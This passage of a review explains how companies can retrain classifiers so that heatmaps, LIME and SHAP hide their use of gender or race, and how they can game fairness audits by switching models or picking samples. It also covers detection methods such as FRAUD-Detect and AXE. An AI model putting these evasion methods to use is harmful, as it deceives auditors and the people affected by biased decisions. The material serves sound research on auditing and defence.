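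where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the gradient map of the new classifier. Both classifiers have the same accuracy on training, validation and test data, so no held-back set of real examples can tell them apart.

The proof starts with coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ that run along the data and coordinates $v_1, \dots, v_{D-d}$ that lead away from it, so that every real input has $v = 0$. Near a piece of the manifold, the new classifier is

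$$\tilde g(u, v) = g(u, 0) + \sum_j t_j(u)\, v_j$$

where $t_j$ is the value that the target prescribes for the direction $v_j$. On real data all the $v_j$ are zero, so the sum vanishes and the prediction stays the same. But the derivative in the direction $v_j$ is $t_j$, as the provider wanted. A curved manifold needs many such pieces, and the proof blends them smoothly with weights that add up to 1, which preserves both properties.

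A heatmap shows only relative importance, so the provider can rescale all values to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 so that no squared difference exceeds 1. The $D - d$ free directions match the target exactly, while the $d$ directions along the data may each be off by up to 1. The average squared error is therefore at most $d/D$.

For Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing pictures have 784 pixels each, Anders and colleagues approximated the data around each image with 30 dimensions, which gives a bound of 30/784, or about 0.04. This bound alone doesn't guarantee a recognizable picture, because even a blank map has an error of only 0.025 if the target is 0.5 on a tenth of the pixels and 0 elsewhere. But the provider can make the free derivatives large enough to drown out the fixed ones.

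The theorem also holds for input times gradient, but a pixel of value 0 always gets zero importance under that method, so the data may need to be shifted first. The same proof covers a basic form of LRP for networks built from ReLU units. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, although activations in a late layer presumably also leave many directions free. The network that always showed a flat Grad-CAM map used one such direction, a feature map that never varied and had a large weight.

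### The bank's model in numbers

The bank that scored applicants mainly by gender is the simplest case of the theorem. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs up to 1. Because taxes are always 0.4 times income, the expression 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score. With the weights in the order gender, income, taxes, Anders and colleagues added 1,000 times this expression:

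$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \times (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

For example, a man has an income of 1 and has paid taxes of 0.4. The table shows his input-times-gradient explanation, which is what each input contributes to his score.

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Score | Gender's share of absolute contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

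In both models, a woman scores 1.8 points less than a man with the same income. Raising income from 0 to 1, with taxes rising with it, adds only 0.1 points. So among real applicants, gender still affects the score 18 times as much as moving from the lowest income to the highest.

The deletion test would nevertheless support the manipulated explanation. Setting the man's income to 0 while leaving his taxes at 0.4 lowers his score from 1.0 to −399.1, whereas deleting his gender lowers it by only 0.9. But the first change creates an impossible applicant, who pays taxes on no income. A provider who controls how the model responds to such applicants also controls the outcome of the test, so the objection to unnatural inputs is decisive here. The same could happen with images, because a photograph with squares of random colours is also off the data manifold.

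Anders and colleagues used synthetic applicants because the licences of two real credit datasets didn't allow them to publish their results. The example is also deliberately simple. Anyone who saw a weight of −1,000 on taxes would question it, but the free directions of an image classifier are much harder to inspect.

### The heatmaps in the shape of 42

For deep networks, Anders and colleagues couldn't write down the new classifier, so they trained it. Their objective resembles that of Heo and colleagues, except that the first term penalizes any departure from the original network's outputs:

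$$\sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\rVert^2$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 4$ and a target map in the shape of the number 42. A four-layer convolutional network classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and VGG16 classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10. On test images not used in the retraining, the new maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared difference between the new and original class probabilities was around 0.001.

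Anders and colleagues report a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent. This fits the two simpler datasets, where accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.24 percentage points, depending on the explanation method. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, from 92.5%. Under the theorem, accuracy would not fall, but a real network has limited flexibility and trains on a limited number of images.

The maps changed mainly where the theory predicts. When the researchers kept only the part of each map that runs along the data, the maps from the original and manipulated networks looked similar.

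### A false statement or a true answer to another question

The manipulated bank model has a correct gradient map. If an applicant's income rose by one unit and the taxes stayed the same, the score would rise by 400.1. Nobody tampered with the calculation, and an auditor who repeated it would get the same numbers. On this reading, the explanation is true, and the auditor's error was to treat derivatives as reasons. Samek and colleagues had already written in 2015 that partial derivatives show which changes would make an image belong more or less to a class but, strictly speaking, do not explain the classifier's decision.

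Explanations can diverge in this way without any manipulation. Shanklin and colleagues describe a lender's model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A standard explanation method assigns 2 points of the joint effect to each factor, so a letter that gives two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the problems named in the letter. The letter correctly reports how the method divides responsibility, but it doesn't show the applicant which single change would help most.

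The other reading is that the bank's explanation is false as an answer to the auditor's question, which was what makes the bank accept some applicants and reject others. All the applicants pay 40% tax, so the effect of income without taxes is irrelevant, and an explanation that makes gender look negligible is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation is accurate or inaccurate only relative to the claim people take it to make, and that its purpose and setting must determine what that claim is.

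American credit law partly settles what makes an explanation false. According to the official interpretation of the rules, a lender's stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and they must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A notice that named only income and taxes would break the second requirement, because gender was plainly a principal reason among real applicants. It might seem to comply because the manipulated model does score income and taxes, with very large weights.

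Even a comparison with real applicants can mislead if it treats linked inputs separately. One method the interpretation permits is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose the bank rejects a woman with an income of 0.5, and the typical person who barely passed is a man with an income of 0.6. Under the manipulated model, she is 1.8 points behind on gender and 40.01 points behind on income, but 40 points ahead on taxes, so income looks like the main reason. If income and taxes count as a single factor, she is only 0.01 points behind on it, and gender is the main reason again. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed grouping related inputs in this way, though to make the reasons easier to communicate, not to prevent fair-washing.

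The second reading seems better for judging fair-washing, because an auditor relies on what the explanation appears to show about real decisions. The first reading identifies the fault. The explanation method works as designed, but the provider exploits the difference between what the method computes and what people think it shows.

### Equal outputs and equal explanations

The principle of implementation invariance might seem to rule out such manipulation. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this name, require an explanation method to treat two networks identically if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that their outputs are equal for all inputs. They reason that an explanation assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the internal wiring shouldn't matter.

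Gradient maps satisfy the requirement because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. LRP can violate it because its rules pass relevance through the individual layers. Grad-CAM can violate it too. If the earlier small network exchanged the same cells for every input, its scores would always match the first network's, but its maps would not.

The axiom doesn't protect gradient maps from manipulation, however, because the original and manipulated classifiers agree only on real data. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines the requirement over the model's whole domain, which for an image classifier includes every arrangement of random pixels. The bank's two models give very different scores to someone who pays taxes on no income, so they are different functions, and the axiom allows them to have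 different explanations.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states a stronger principle, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. If "the same decisions" means decisions on real data, the theorem of Anders and colleagues shows that gradient maps fail this test, and the fault lies with the method rather than the manipulated model. The principle rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.

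That assumption is doubtful in the cases that matter most to an auditor. Suppose that in all available photographs the doctors are men with stethoscopes and the nurses are women without them. One classifier relies on faces and another on stethoscopes, and they agree on every photograph. An auditor would want very different explanations for the two, because the face classifier will misclassify female doctors. Under the stronger principle, a faithful method would have to give both the same explanation.

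An explanation can distinguish these classifiers only if it reflects what they do on inputs missing from the data, but the provider is free to change the model on those inputs. Ignoring them removes this freedom but makes the classifiers indistinguishable. The bank's case is easier because men and women can have the same income, so the data show how much gender matters. When a sensitive attribute always coincides with a harmless one, real data alone can't show which one the model uses.

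### What "false" means in active fooling

Heo and colleagues define active fooling as making explanations false. A swapped Grad-CAM map still contains the values that the Grad-CAM formula gives for the retrained network, so "false" can't mean miscalculated. It also can't just mean different from the original map, because retraining might have changed what the network bases its predictions on.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a more useful standard in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where an interpretation is faithful if the causal chain it presents matches how the model reached its answer. A heatmap doesn't describe a causal chain, but viewers infer one from it. When the map for "elephant" highlights a fire engine, they conclude that the network answered "elephant" because of the fire engine. The map is false in this sense if the fire engine had little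 effect on the answer. One test is to replace the fire engine with a plausible background and check whether the elephant score falls.

By the same standard, a passively fooled map can be false too. Heo and colleagues reported a deletion test only for maps from Top-k fooling, a passive method, and they called those maps wrong because the highlighted pixels mattered less than random ones. Passive and active fooling therefore differ in what the map suggests, not in whether it is true. An actively fooled map suggests a particular wrong reason that a viewer could believe, while a passively fooled one highlights pixels that suggest no sensible reason.

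## Whether a fooled explanation can make a biased model pass as fair

A developer finds that a network for predicting incomes relies on race, and retrains it to hide this instead of fixing it. The regulator checks the network's accuracy, sees nothing suspicious in its explanations and approves it. Heo and colleagues use this story to motivate their work. They argue that the regulator can't detect the bias without the original model or the training data. The argument has five premises:

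1. The model uses a sensitive attribute.
2. The auditor relies on explanations to find out whether it does.
3. The provider can change the explanations with little loss of accuracy.
4. The auditor has no original model to compare with the manipulated one.
5. No other check would reveal the bias.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. The experiments with elephants and fire engines support only the premise about accuracy, because they don't involve unfair treatment of people.

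### The income example

In one experiment on data about people, Heo and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers on the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network's LRP explanation showed high importance for race and sex. They then retrained the network with Location fooling, using a mask that set the target importance of these two features to zero. Afterward, the explanation no longer revealed the bias, and the accuracy was still 76.8%.

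That accuracy makes the demonstration weak. A program that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for everyone is right about 76% of the time, because about that share of people in the dataset earn that little. The network did less than one percentage point better, whereas ordinary classifiers reach about 85% on this dataset. It had apparently learned little about who earns more, so it had little accuracy to lose. It may also have had little bias to hide, since a program that predicts a low income for everyone treats men and women identically.

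The unchanged accuracy also doesn't show whether the retraining hid the bias or removed it. If race and sex contributed almost nothing to the network's accuracy, a network that had stopped using them would score the same. The deletion test on DenseNet121 doesn't settle this, because it tested a different network, which classified photographs. Comparing how often the network predicted high incomes for men and for women, before and after the retraining, would have been more informative.

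### Hiding an attribute from six explanation methods

A more thorough test of the same idea comes from Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers on four datasets: the Adult data, German credit records, bank marketing records and the Florida reoffending data. Then they retrained each network to hide one sensitive feature, such as gender, race or age. With $L$ for the classification loss, $x_{ij}$ for the value of the sensitive feature $j$ for person $i$, and $n$ for the number of people, the retraining minimized

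$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

with $\alpha = 3$. The added penalty is small when a slight change in the sensitive feature would hardly affect the loss for anyone in the training data.

The retraining changed the results of all six explanation methods tested: gradients, a variant of the gradient map, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. The last two are popular for tabular data. LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features by comparing the person with others. For the largest networks on the Adult data, gender was among the five most important features for between 1,985 and 4,511 people before the retraining, depending on the method, and for at most 29 afterward.

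This reduced accuracy more than fooling the ImageNet networks did. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on new people fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the feature, and between 7% and 19% of the predictions changed. These changes may not matter if nobody outside the company has used the model, but existing customers could notice that one result in ten is different.

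A provider can also fool LIME and SHAP while barely changing a model's decisions about real people. As Hinns and colleagues explain, both methods test a model on artificial inputs that often lie off the data manifold. The provider can therefore build a model that makes biased decisions about real people but gives harmless answers to these artificial inputs.

Dimanov and colleagues had to show that their networks still used the sensitive feature. Their penalty only requires the loss to be flat around the values that real people have. Suppose gender is coded as $s = 0$ for women and $s = 1$ for men, and the score depends on it as follows:

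$$f(s) = 0.2 + 0.6\,(3s^2 - 2s^3), \qquad f'(s) = 3.6\,s(1-s)$$

The derivative is zero at both 0 and 1, so the gradient map shows gender as irrelevant for every real person, even though women score 0.2 and men 0.8. The curve rises only between the two values, where there are no people. To check whether their manipulated networks still used the sensitive feature, Dimanov and colleagues compared them with networks trained with that feature held constant. The manipulated networks were more accurate, which suggests that they had not learned to ignore the feature.

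A curve with flat ends can't fully explain the results, though. Integrated gradients and SHAP compare a person with a reference input or with other people, so they would detect the jump from 0.2 to 0.8 whenever the comparison involves the other gender. Yet both methods ranked gender much lower after the retraining. Some of the networks may really have come to rely less on gender and more on related features, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife.

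The measurements of unfairness fit this reading. Dimanov and colleagues compared groups on their rate of favourable predictions, that same rate among people who deserved a favourable prediction, and the accuracy of the predictions. After the retraining, the networks were more unfair for some features and less unfair for others, with no consistent pattern. A provider who used this method couldn't be sure of keeping the old bias and might reduce it by accident.

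Whether a model uses a sensitive attribute is a different question from whether it treats groups equally. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with five people and a model that ignores gender. The model judges everyone by one other feature and makes a single mistake, rejecting the only woman, who deserved to be accepted. It accepts both deserving men and rejects the two undeserving ones, so its acceptance rate is 100% for deserving men and 0% for deserving women. An accurate explanation would still show that gender had no influence. An auditor who checked the explanation only for gender would therefore approve this model without anyone having tampered with it.

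### Tables and photographs

For tabular data with named features, passive fooling is enough to reassure an auditor. If race and sex are at the bottom of the explanation's feature ranking, most readers will conclude that the model doesn't use them. The provider doesn't need to invent a false reason for the model's decisions, because readers can attribute them to income, education and the other features.

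Photographs have no explicit feature for race or sex, so a heatmap shows bias through the regions it highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues found bias in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses when its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Moving the highlighting to the frame would look suspicious. To make the classifier look fair, the heatmap would have to highlight something that a good classifier might use, such as a stethoscope. That would be active fooling, which succeeded much less often than passive fooling in the ImageNet experiments.

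It would also be harder to set up than the swap of elephants and fire engines, where the original heatmap for each class served as the target for the other. A classifier whose only classes are "doctor" and "nurse" has no heatmap for "stethoscope", so the provider would have to mark the stethoscopes by hand or find them with another model. Passive fooling might still be enough if the auditor used software that measured only how much of the highlighting fell on faces, since a heatmap that highlighted the image's frame would pass that test.

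Some biases would not show up in a heatmap even without fooling, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network relied on but not which features it used there. If the heatmap highlights a face, the network could be using sex, age or a smile. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the pixels that show the lesion also show the colour of the skin.

No published study seems to have retrained an image classifier so that its heatmaps avoid a sensitive trait and then shown those heatmaps to people looking for bias. The nearest experiment, in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2024), used a different kind of visual explanation, the photographs that activate a unit of a network most strongly. If almost all of a unit's top photographs show men, an auditor may suspect that the network relies on gender. The researchers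 aimed to make these photographs more balanced without making the network's predictions any fairer.

They used AlexNet and about 14,000 photographs of people with labels for gender, race and age. The retraining combined a term that preserved the network's outputs with the penalty

$$\lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \rho_0 - \rho_1 \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the units' average activations for the two genders, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the averages of the squared activations. If both averages match, photographs of one gender should no longer dominate the top of the ranking. The researchers applied the penalty to all the units in the second-to-last layer that seemed to respond to people, so that the bias could not simply move from one such unit to another.

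Afterwards, more units had top photographs with a balanced mix of men and women, and for one unit the ratio of the smaller group to the larger almost doubled. AlexNet's accuracy barely changed, from 56.45% to 56.56%. The table gives two measures, in percentage points, of how unfair its predictions were for the three classes of people it recognizes. The prediction gap is the difference between how often the network predicts the class for men and for women. The recognition gap is the same difference among people who belong to the class.

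| Class | Prediction gap, before | Prediction gap, after | Recognition gap, before | Recognition gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 | 3.14 | 76.92 | 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 | 1.90 | 12.34 | 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 | 0.24 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Nanfack and colleagues say that, in relative terms, the prediction gaps changed by at most 1% and the recognition gaps by at most 4%. These limits hold only in percentage points, since the prediction gap for bridegrooms shrank by 29%. Bridegrooms are also a poor test because they are men by definition. The better evidence comes from baseball players, whom the network recognized far more often in one gender than in the other. The retraining left most of this gap in place, and the change of 3.85 points could come from a single photograph in a group of 26.

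This is the clearest demonstration of fair-washing with pictures, but it assumes that the provider has gender labels for the photographs and the auditor doesn't. An auditor with the labels could have computed the figures in the table and found the bias directly.

Other researchers have gained more control over what such pictures show. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks respond to natural images. Bareeva and colleagues used a picture of a penguin to disguise a weapon detector. Neither group meant to conceal unequal treatment of people, but a provider could try to adapt their methods to do so.

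### Whether people believe the explanation

A manipulated explanation helps the provider only if it changes people's minds. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender stood out as facts to exclude, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court as facts to use.

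Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. Its accuracy was 83.3%. Because it was a set of if-then rules, the researchers could show it to some students directly. They also produced three stand-in explanations, which each matched the model's predictions for about 97% to 99% of defendants. In the main experiment, 41 of the original students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

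| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The students trusted the model after seeing the misleading explanations even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

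The experiment also bears on whether passive or active fooling reassures people more. The second explanation left out the objectionable features without adding any of the reasons the students wanted, much as passive fooling does. The third added believable reasons that the model didn't use, which is closer to active fooling. With groups this small, the difference between 70% and 88% amounts to about two students. Most of the reassurance came from leaving out race and gender, and adding good reasons while race and gender were still visible had no effect. All of these explanations were lists of named features, so the result supports the income example better than it supports any claim about heatmaps on photographs.

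People's reactions to a list of features are not always a good guide to fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review of experiments and surveys, describes a study in which respondents generally disliked using race and gender to assess defendants before trial. Their support rose substantially once they learned that including these features could improve outcomes for minorities. In another study in the review, explanations that listed every input and its influence made people more confident that they understood the model, so they rated it as fairer. Explanations that showed similar cases, or which changes would alter the result, were better at exposing unequal treatment.

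Even explanations that nobody has manipulated may fail to reveal a bias. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on artificial clues that they had added to the images. They tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, assuming that the user didn't know which clue to look for. All three were ineffective, especially for clues that are not visible as separate objects, such as a blurred background. The heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on such a clue when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to measure whether explanations can detect unknown clues, and concludes that some may.

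If Adebayo and colleagues are right, an auditor who relies on heatmaps could miss many biases even without fooling. The provider of a biased model would have a reason to retrain it only if the bias was already visible in the heatmaps, as it was in the classifier for doctors and nurses. The provider of a fair model might also be tempted to retrain it, to remove a false sign of bias.

### Comparing outcomes instead

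An auditor without the original model can still run the manipulated one on people whose race or sex is known. The auditor can compare how often each group gets a favourable prediction, or change each person's recorded sex, leave everything else alone, and see whether the prediction changes. Neither check uses an explanation, so retraining a model to produce different heatmaps doesn't defeat it. In the example of the curve with flat ends, changing a woman's recorded gender would raise her score from 0.2 to 0.8. The bank that hid its use of gender behind income and taxes would fail the same check.

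This is a serious objection to the claim that the regulator can't detect the bias. The researchers who hid bias from explanations had to use such comparisons themselves to measure how much remained. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six students ask interactively how the bail model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one trusted it, although most students had accepted the same model after seeing a misleading explanation.

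US law already encourages auditors to look at outcomes. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court held that a hiring process can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if it doesn't use the protected attribute. A common measure of such effects is the disparate impact ratio, which compares two groups by dividing the lower rate of favourable outcomes by the higher one. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and many rules require at least 0.8. A regulator who applies this standard would use explanations only as additional evidence, if at all.

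Changing the recorded sex misses a model that infers sex from other features. Comparing the groups would catch that model, but wouldn't show whether there is a legitimate reason for the gap. Changing the sex is also harder with photographs, because they have no entry for it. An auditor would have to edit the picture, and the edit might change other things that affect the network's output. Comparing the groups works for photographs too, as long as the auditor has labels.

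Equal outcomes don't guarantee equal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one. An audit that compared only approvals would miss this. But they also argue that explanations produced after the fact can't certify fair reasoning, because judging whether reasoning is fair depends on assumptions about what causes what. For example, it is unclear which of an applicant's other features should change along with their sex.

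A rejected applicant, unlike an auditor, can't compare the model's decisions across groups and usually can't run the model on altered data. Fair-washing by fooled explanations is therefore more likely to deflect individual complaints than to deceive a regulator who examines the model, as is also the case with stand-in models.

### When the provider manipulates the audit

Comparing outcomes exposes a biased model only if the auditor tests the model the company actually uses, on people whose predictions show the bias. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that submits one model for the audit and then deploys another. The new model must match the first model's predictions for the limited number of people whose predictions the auditor recorded, but the company can change the predictions for everyone else as it likes.

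To widen the gap between the groups, the company accepts people it had rejected in the favoured group and rejects people it had accepted in the other. Let $N$ be the number of people whose predictions it would want to change in this way, $B$ the number that the auditor can check and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Verma and colleagues prove that, however the auditor chooses whom to check, the company can increase the gap by at least

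$$\max\left\{\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the audited model accepts half of each group. The company would like to accept the 500 rejected men and reject the 500 accepted women, so $N = 1{,}000$. If the auditor checks 200 of these 1,000 people, 100 from each group, the company cannot change their predictions. It can still change the other 800, so it accepts 900 men and 100 women, and the gap in acceptance rates rises from 0 to 0.8.

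The theorem assumes that the company can choose any set of predictions, however irregular. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew less than the theoretical amount, and checking more people reduced it further. The theorem shows the risk of relying on a single audit, since an auditor who also collected real decisions afterward would easily notice acceptance rates of 90% and 10%.

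Lafargue and colleagues consider a company that keeps the same model but chooses which people the auditor sees. In an invented example, a model accepts 30% of men and 9% of women, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.3. A random sample of 300 men and 200 women should include about 90 accepted men and 18 accepted women. If the company instead submits 300 men and 200 women of whom 75 men and 27 women were accepted, the rates are 25% and 13.5%, and the ratio rises to 0.54.

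The researchers assumed that a higher authority could inspect the full dataset and test whether the sample was representative. They developed several ways to improve the ratio while keeping the sample statistically similar to the original data. One method gives some people a greater chance of being in the sample, and another replaces people with similar people. They then searched for the sample with the highest ratio among those that passed all seven of their statistical tests. The table shows the best result for each dataset at sample sizes of 10% and 20% of the original data.

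| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

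The manipulated samples reached the usual threshold of 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of these had a true ratio not far below the threshold. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few people has a large effect on the ratio. On the other four datasets, the company could make the model look somewhat fairer but couldn't get it past the threshold undetected. These conditions favour the company, which knows which tests the authority will use and can pick the best of many samples.

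Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample, to ask for access to the full dataset, and to combine several tests. They found that a large sample was the most effective protection. With these precautions, comparing outcomes is still a strong check, so the studies of manipulated audits weaken the objection to Heo and colleagues' argument but do not refute it.

They also do little to show that a provider needs fooled explanations. A company that can switch models after the audit can submit a fair model with unmanipulated heatmaps. Fooled explanations become useful when the auditor checks both outcomes and explanations, and the company can manipulate the sample but must submit the real model. A biased model might then pass because the sample looks balanced and the explanation doesn't show that the model uses race.

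### Whether it has happened

The research literature does not seem to document any company retraining a model to hide bias from an explanation method. The scenarios in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* are hypothetical, including one about a bank that prefers a certain demographic group. Lafargue and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. They also mention inconsistent behaviour by Meta's models during auditing. These examples make it realistic to worry that companies will deceive auditors, but neither involves a manipulated explanation.

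The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since successful manipulation would produce explanations that look normal. Providers often have easier options, which is a better reason to doubt that the practice is common. Some programs tell applicants what they could change to get a different decision, and let the provider choose which features these explanations may mention. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* points out that if the provider leaves out race and sex, the explanations will never reveal discrimination. Retraining the model is worth the effort mainly when the auditor insists on choosing and running the explanation method.

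## How fooled explanations can be detected or resisted

An auditor's access to a model largely determines what manipulation they can detect. Some auditors see only the heatmaps in the provider's report, others can also query the model, and a few receive its training data or an earlier version. Many don't get the model's weights, which they usually need to choose and run an explanation method. In an April 2026 dissertation, Noppel knew of no in-depth work on detecting models whose owners have manipulated their explanations. Researchers designed most of the available defences against other attacks, such as altered images.

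### Heatmaps alone

Location fooling is the easiest kind to detect, because an auditor can see the same frame repeated across a few dozen heatmaps. Top-k and Center-mass fooling don't produce this pattern.

A class swap is easy to notice for a different reason: the auditor can see where the elephant is in the photograph. If the map for "elephant" highlights the fire engine, something is wrong with either the network or the explanation. An auditor looking for bias can't make this check, because when the map for "doctor" highlights a stethoscope, nothing in the photograph shows that the network really used the face. Active fooling would therefore be much harder to notice when used for fair-washing than in the cases researchers have tested.

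Asking for more explanations does little to expose a remote service that makes biased decisions and explains them with a fairer-looking stand-in. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Merrer and Trédan showing that, in theory, such a service can hide its true reasons no matter how many requests it receives. In the experiments, catching it took an impractically large number of requests.

### Explanations and predictions

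An auditor who has the model's predictions as well as its explanations can compare outcomes between groups, and a misleading heatmap cannot affect this comparison. The auditor can also use the predictions to check whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour.

For published stand-ins, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved a theorem that is easy to mistake for a proof that nobody can detect fair-washing. It covers a model that accepts or rejects people from two groups and a simple stand-in trained on the model's answers. Let the real model accept a share $p_0$ of one group and $p_1$ of the other, so that the gap between the groups is $\Delta_B = p_0 - p_1$. Among the people in group $a$ whom the real model accepts, the stand-in also accepts a share $T_a$. Among those whom the real model rejects, the stand-in accepts a share $F_a$. The stand-in's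 own gap is then

$$\Delta_I = \big[T_0\,p_0 + F_0(1-p_0)\big] - \big[T_1\,p_1 + F_1(1-p_1)\big]$$

If the stand-in makes errors at the same rates in both groups, this simplifies to

$$\Delta_I = (T - F)\,\Delta_B$$

Since $T - F$ is less than 1 for any imperfect stand-in, even one built honestly makes the model look somewhat fairer than it is. Shamsabadi and colleagues count any understatement of unfairness as fair-washing, whether or not anyone intended it, and conclude that fair-washing cannot be eliminated while the real model is unfair. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because unequal error rates could happen to cancel the understatement.

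By the other half of the theorem, once the real model's acceptance rates are known, the understatement depends only on $T$ and $F$ in each group, so an auditor can detect it by measuring these. For a real model that accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, the table compares an honest stand-in with one built to hide the gap.

| Stand-in | Accepts men / women | $T$, men / women | $F$, men / women | Fidelity, men / women |
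|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 59% / 41% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 95% / 95% |
| Fair-washed | 50% / 50% | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 86% / 86% |

The fair-washed stand-in mostly errs by rejecting men whom the model accepted and accepting women whom it rejected. Comparing fidelity between men and women would not reveal this, since it is 86% for both. The detector FRAUD-Detect looks for such differences in the types of error, using a standard measure of how far two distributions diverge. In tests on reoffending, income and bank marketing data, the divergence could differ by more than 0.6 between honest and fair-washed stand-ins. A provider trying to evade the detector could not get the stand-in's gap below 10 percentage points.

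This is more encouraging than the earlier work of Aïvodji and colleagues, who found that flattering stand-ins carry over to new people and other models and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. However, neither half of the theorem applies to heatmaps, because a heatmap makes no predictions and so has no $T$ or $F$ to measure. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an auditor can detect passive or active fooling.

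A list of important features doesn't predict a model's decisions by itself. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* describes a measure called AXE that uses the list to predict them. For each person, AXE keeps only the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar to that person in those features, and predicts the model's decision from the decisions those people received. The explanation's score is the share of decisions that AXE predicts correctly.

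AXE would give a low score to the explanation from the bank that hid its use of gender behind income and taxes. Suppose the bank lends to everyone with a positive model score. Every man has a model score of at least 0.9 and gets a loan, while every woman has one of at most −0.8 and is refused. AXE can predict every decision from gender, so it gives a score of 1 to an explanation that names gender as the top feature. Income is unrelated to gender in the synthetic data, so an explanation that names income gets about 0.5, no better than guessing. AXE uses only real applicants, so the bank can't raise its AXE score by changing how the model treats impossible ones.

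The researchers tested AXE on a known attack that makes LIME and SHAP show a harmless feature as the most important one when the model decides by race or gender. They replicated the attack with ten manipulated models on credit, reoffending and crime data. Explanations that identified the protected attribute scored between 0.955 and 1, and those that identified the harmless features scored between 0.68 and 0.765. Two other measures, which alter the inputs and track changes in the output much as the deletion test does, did not score the correct explanation higher in half the cases.

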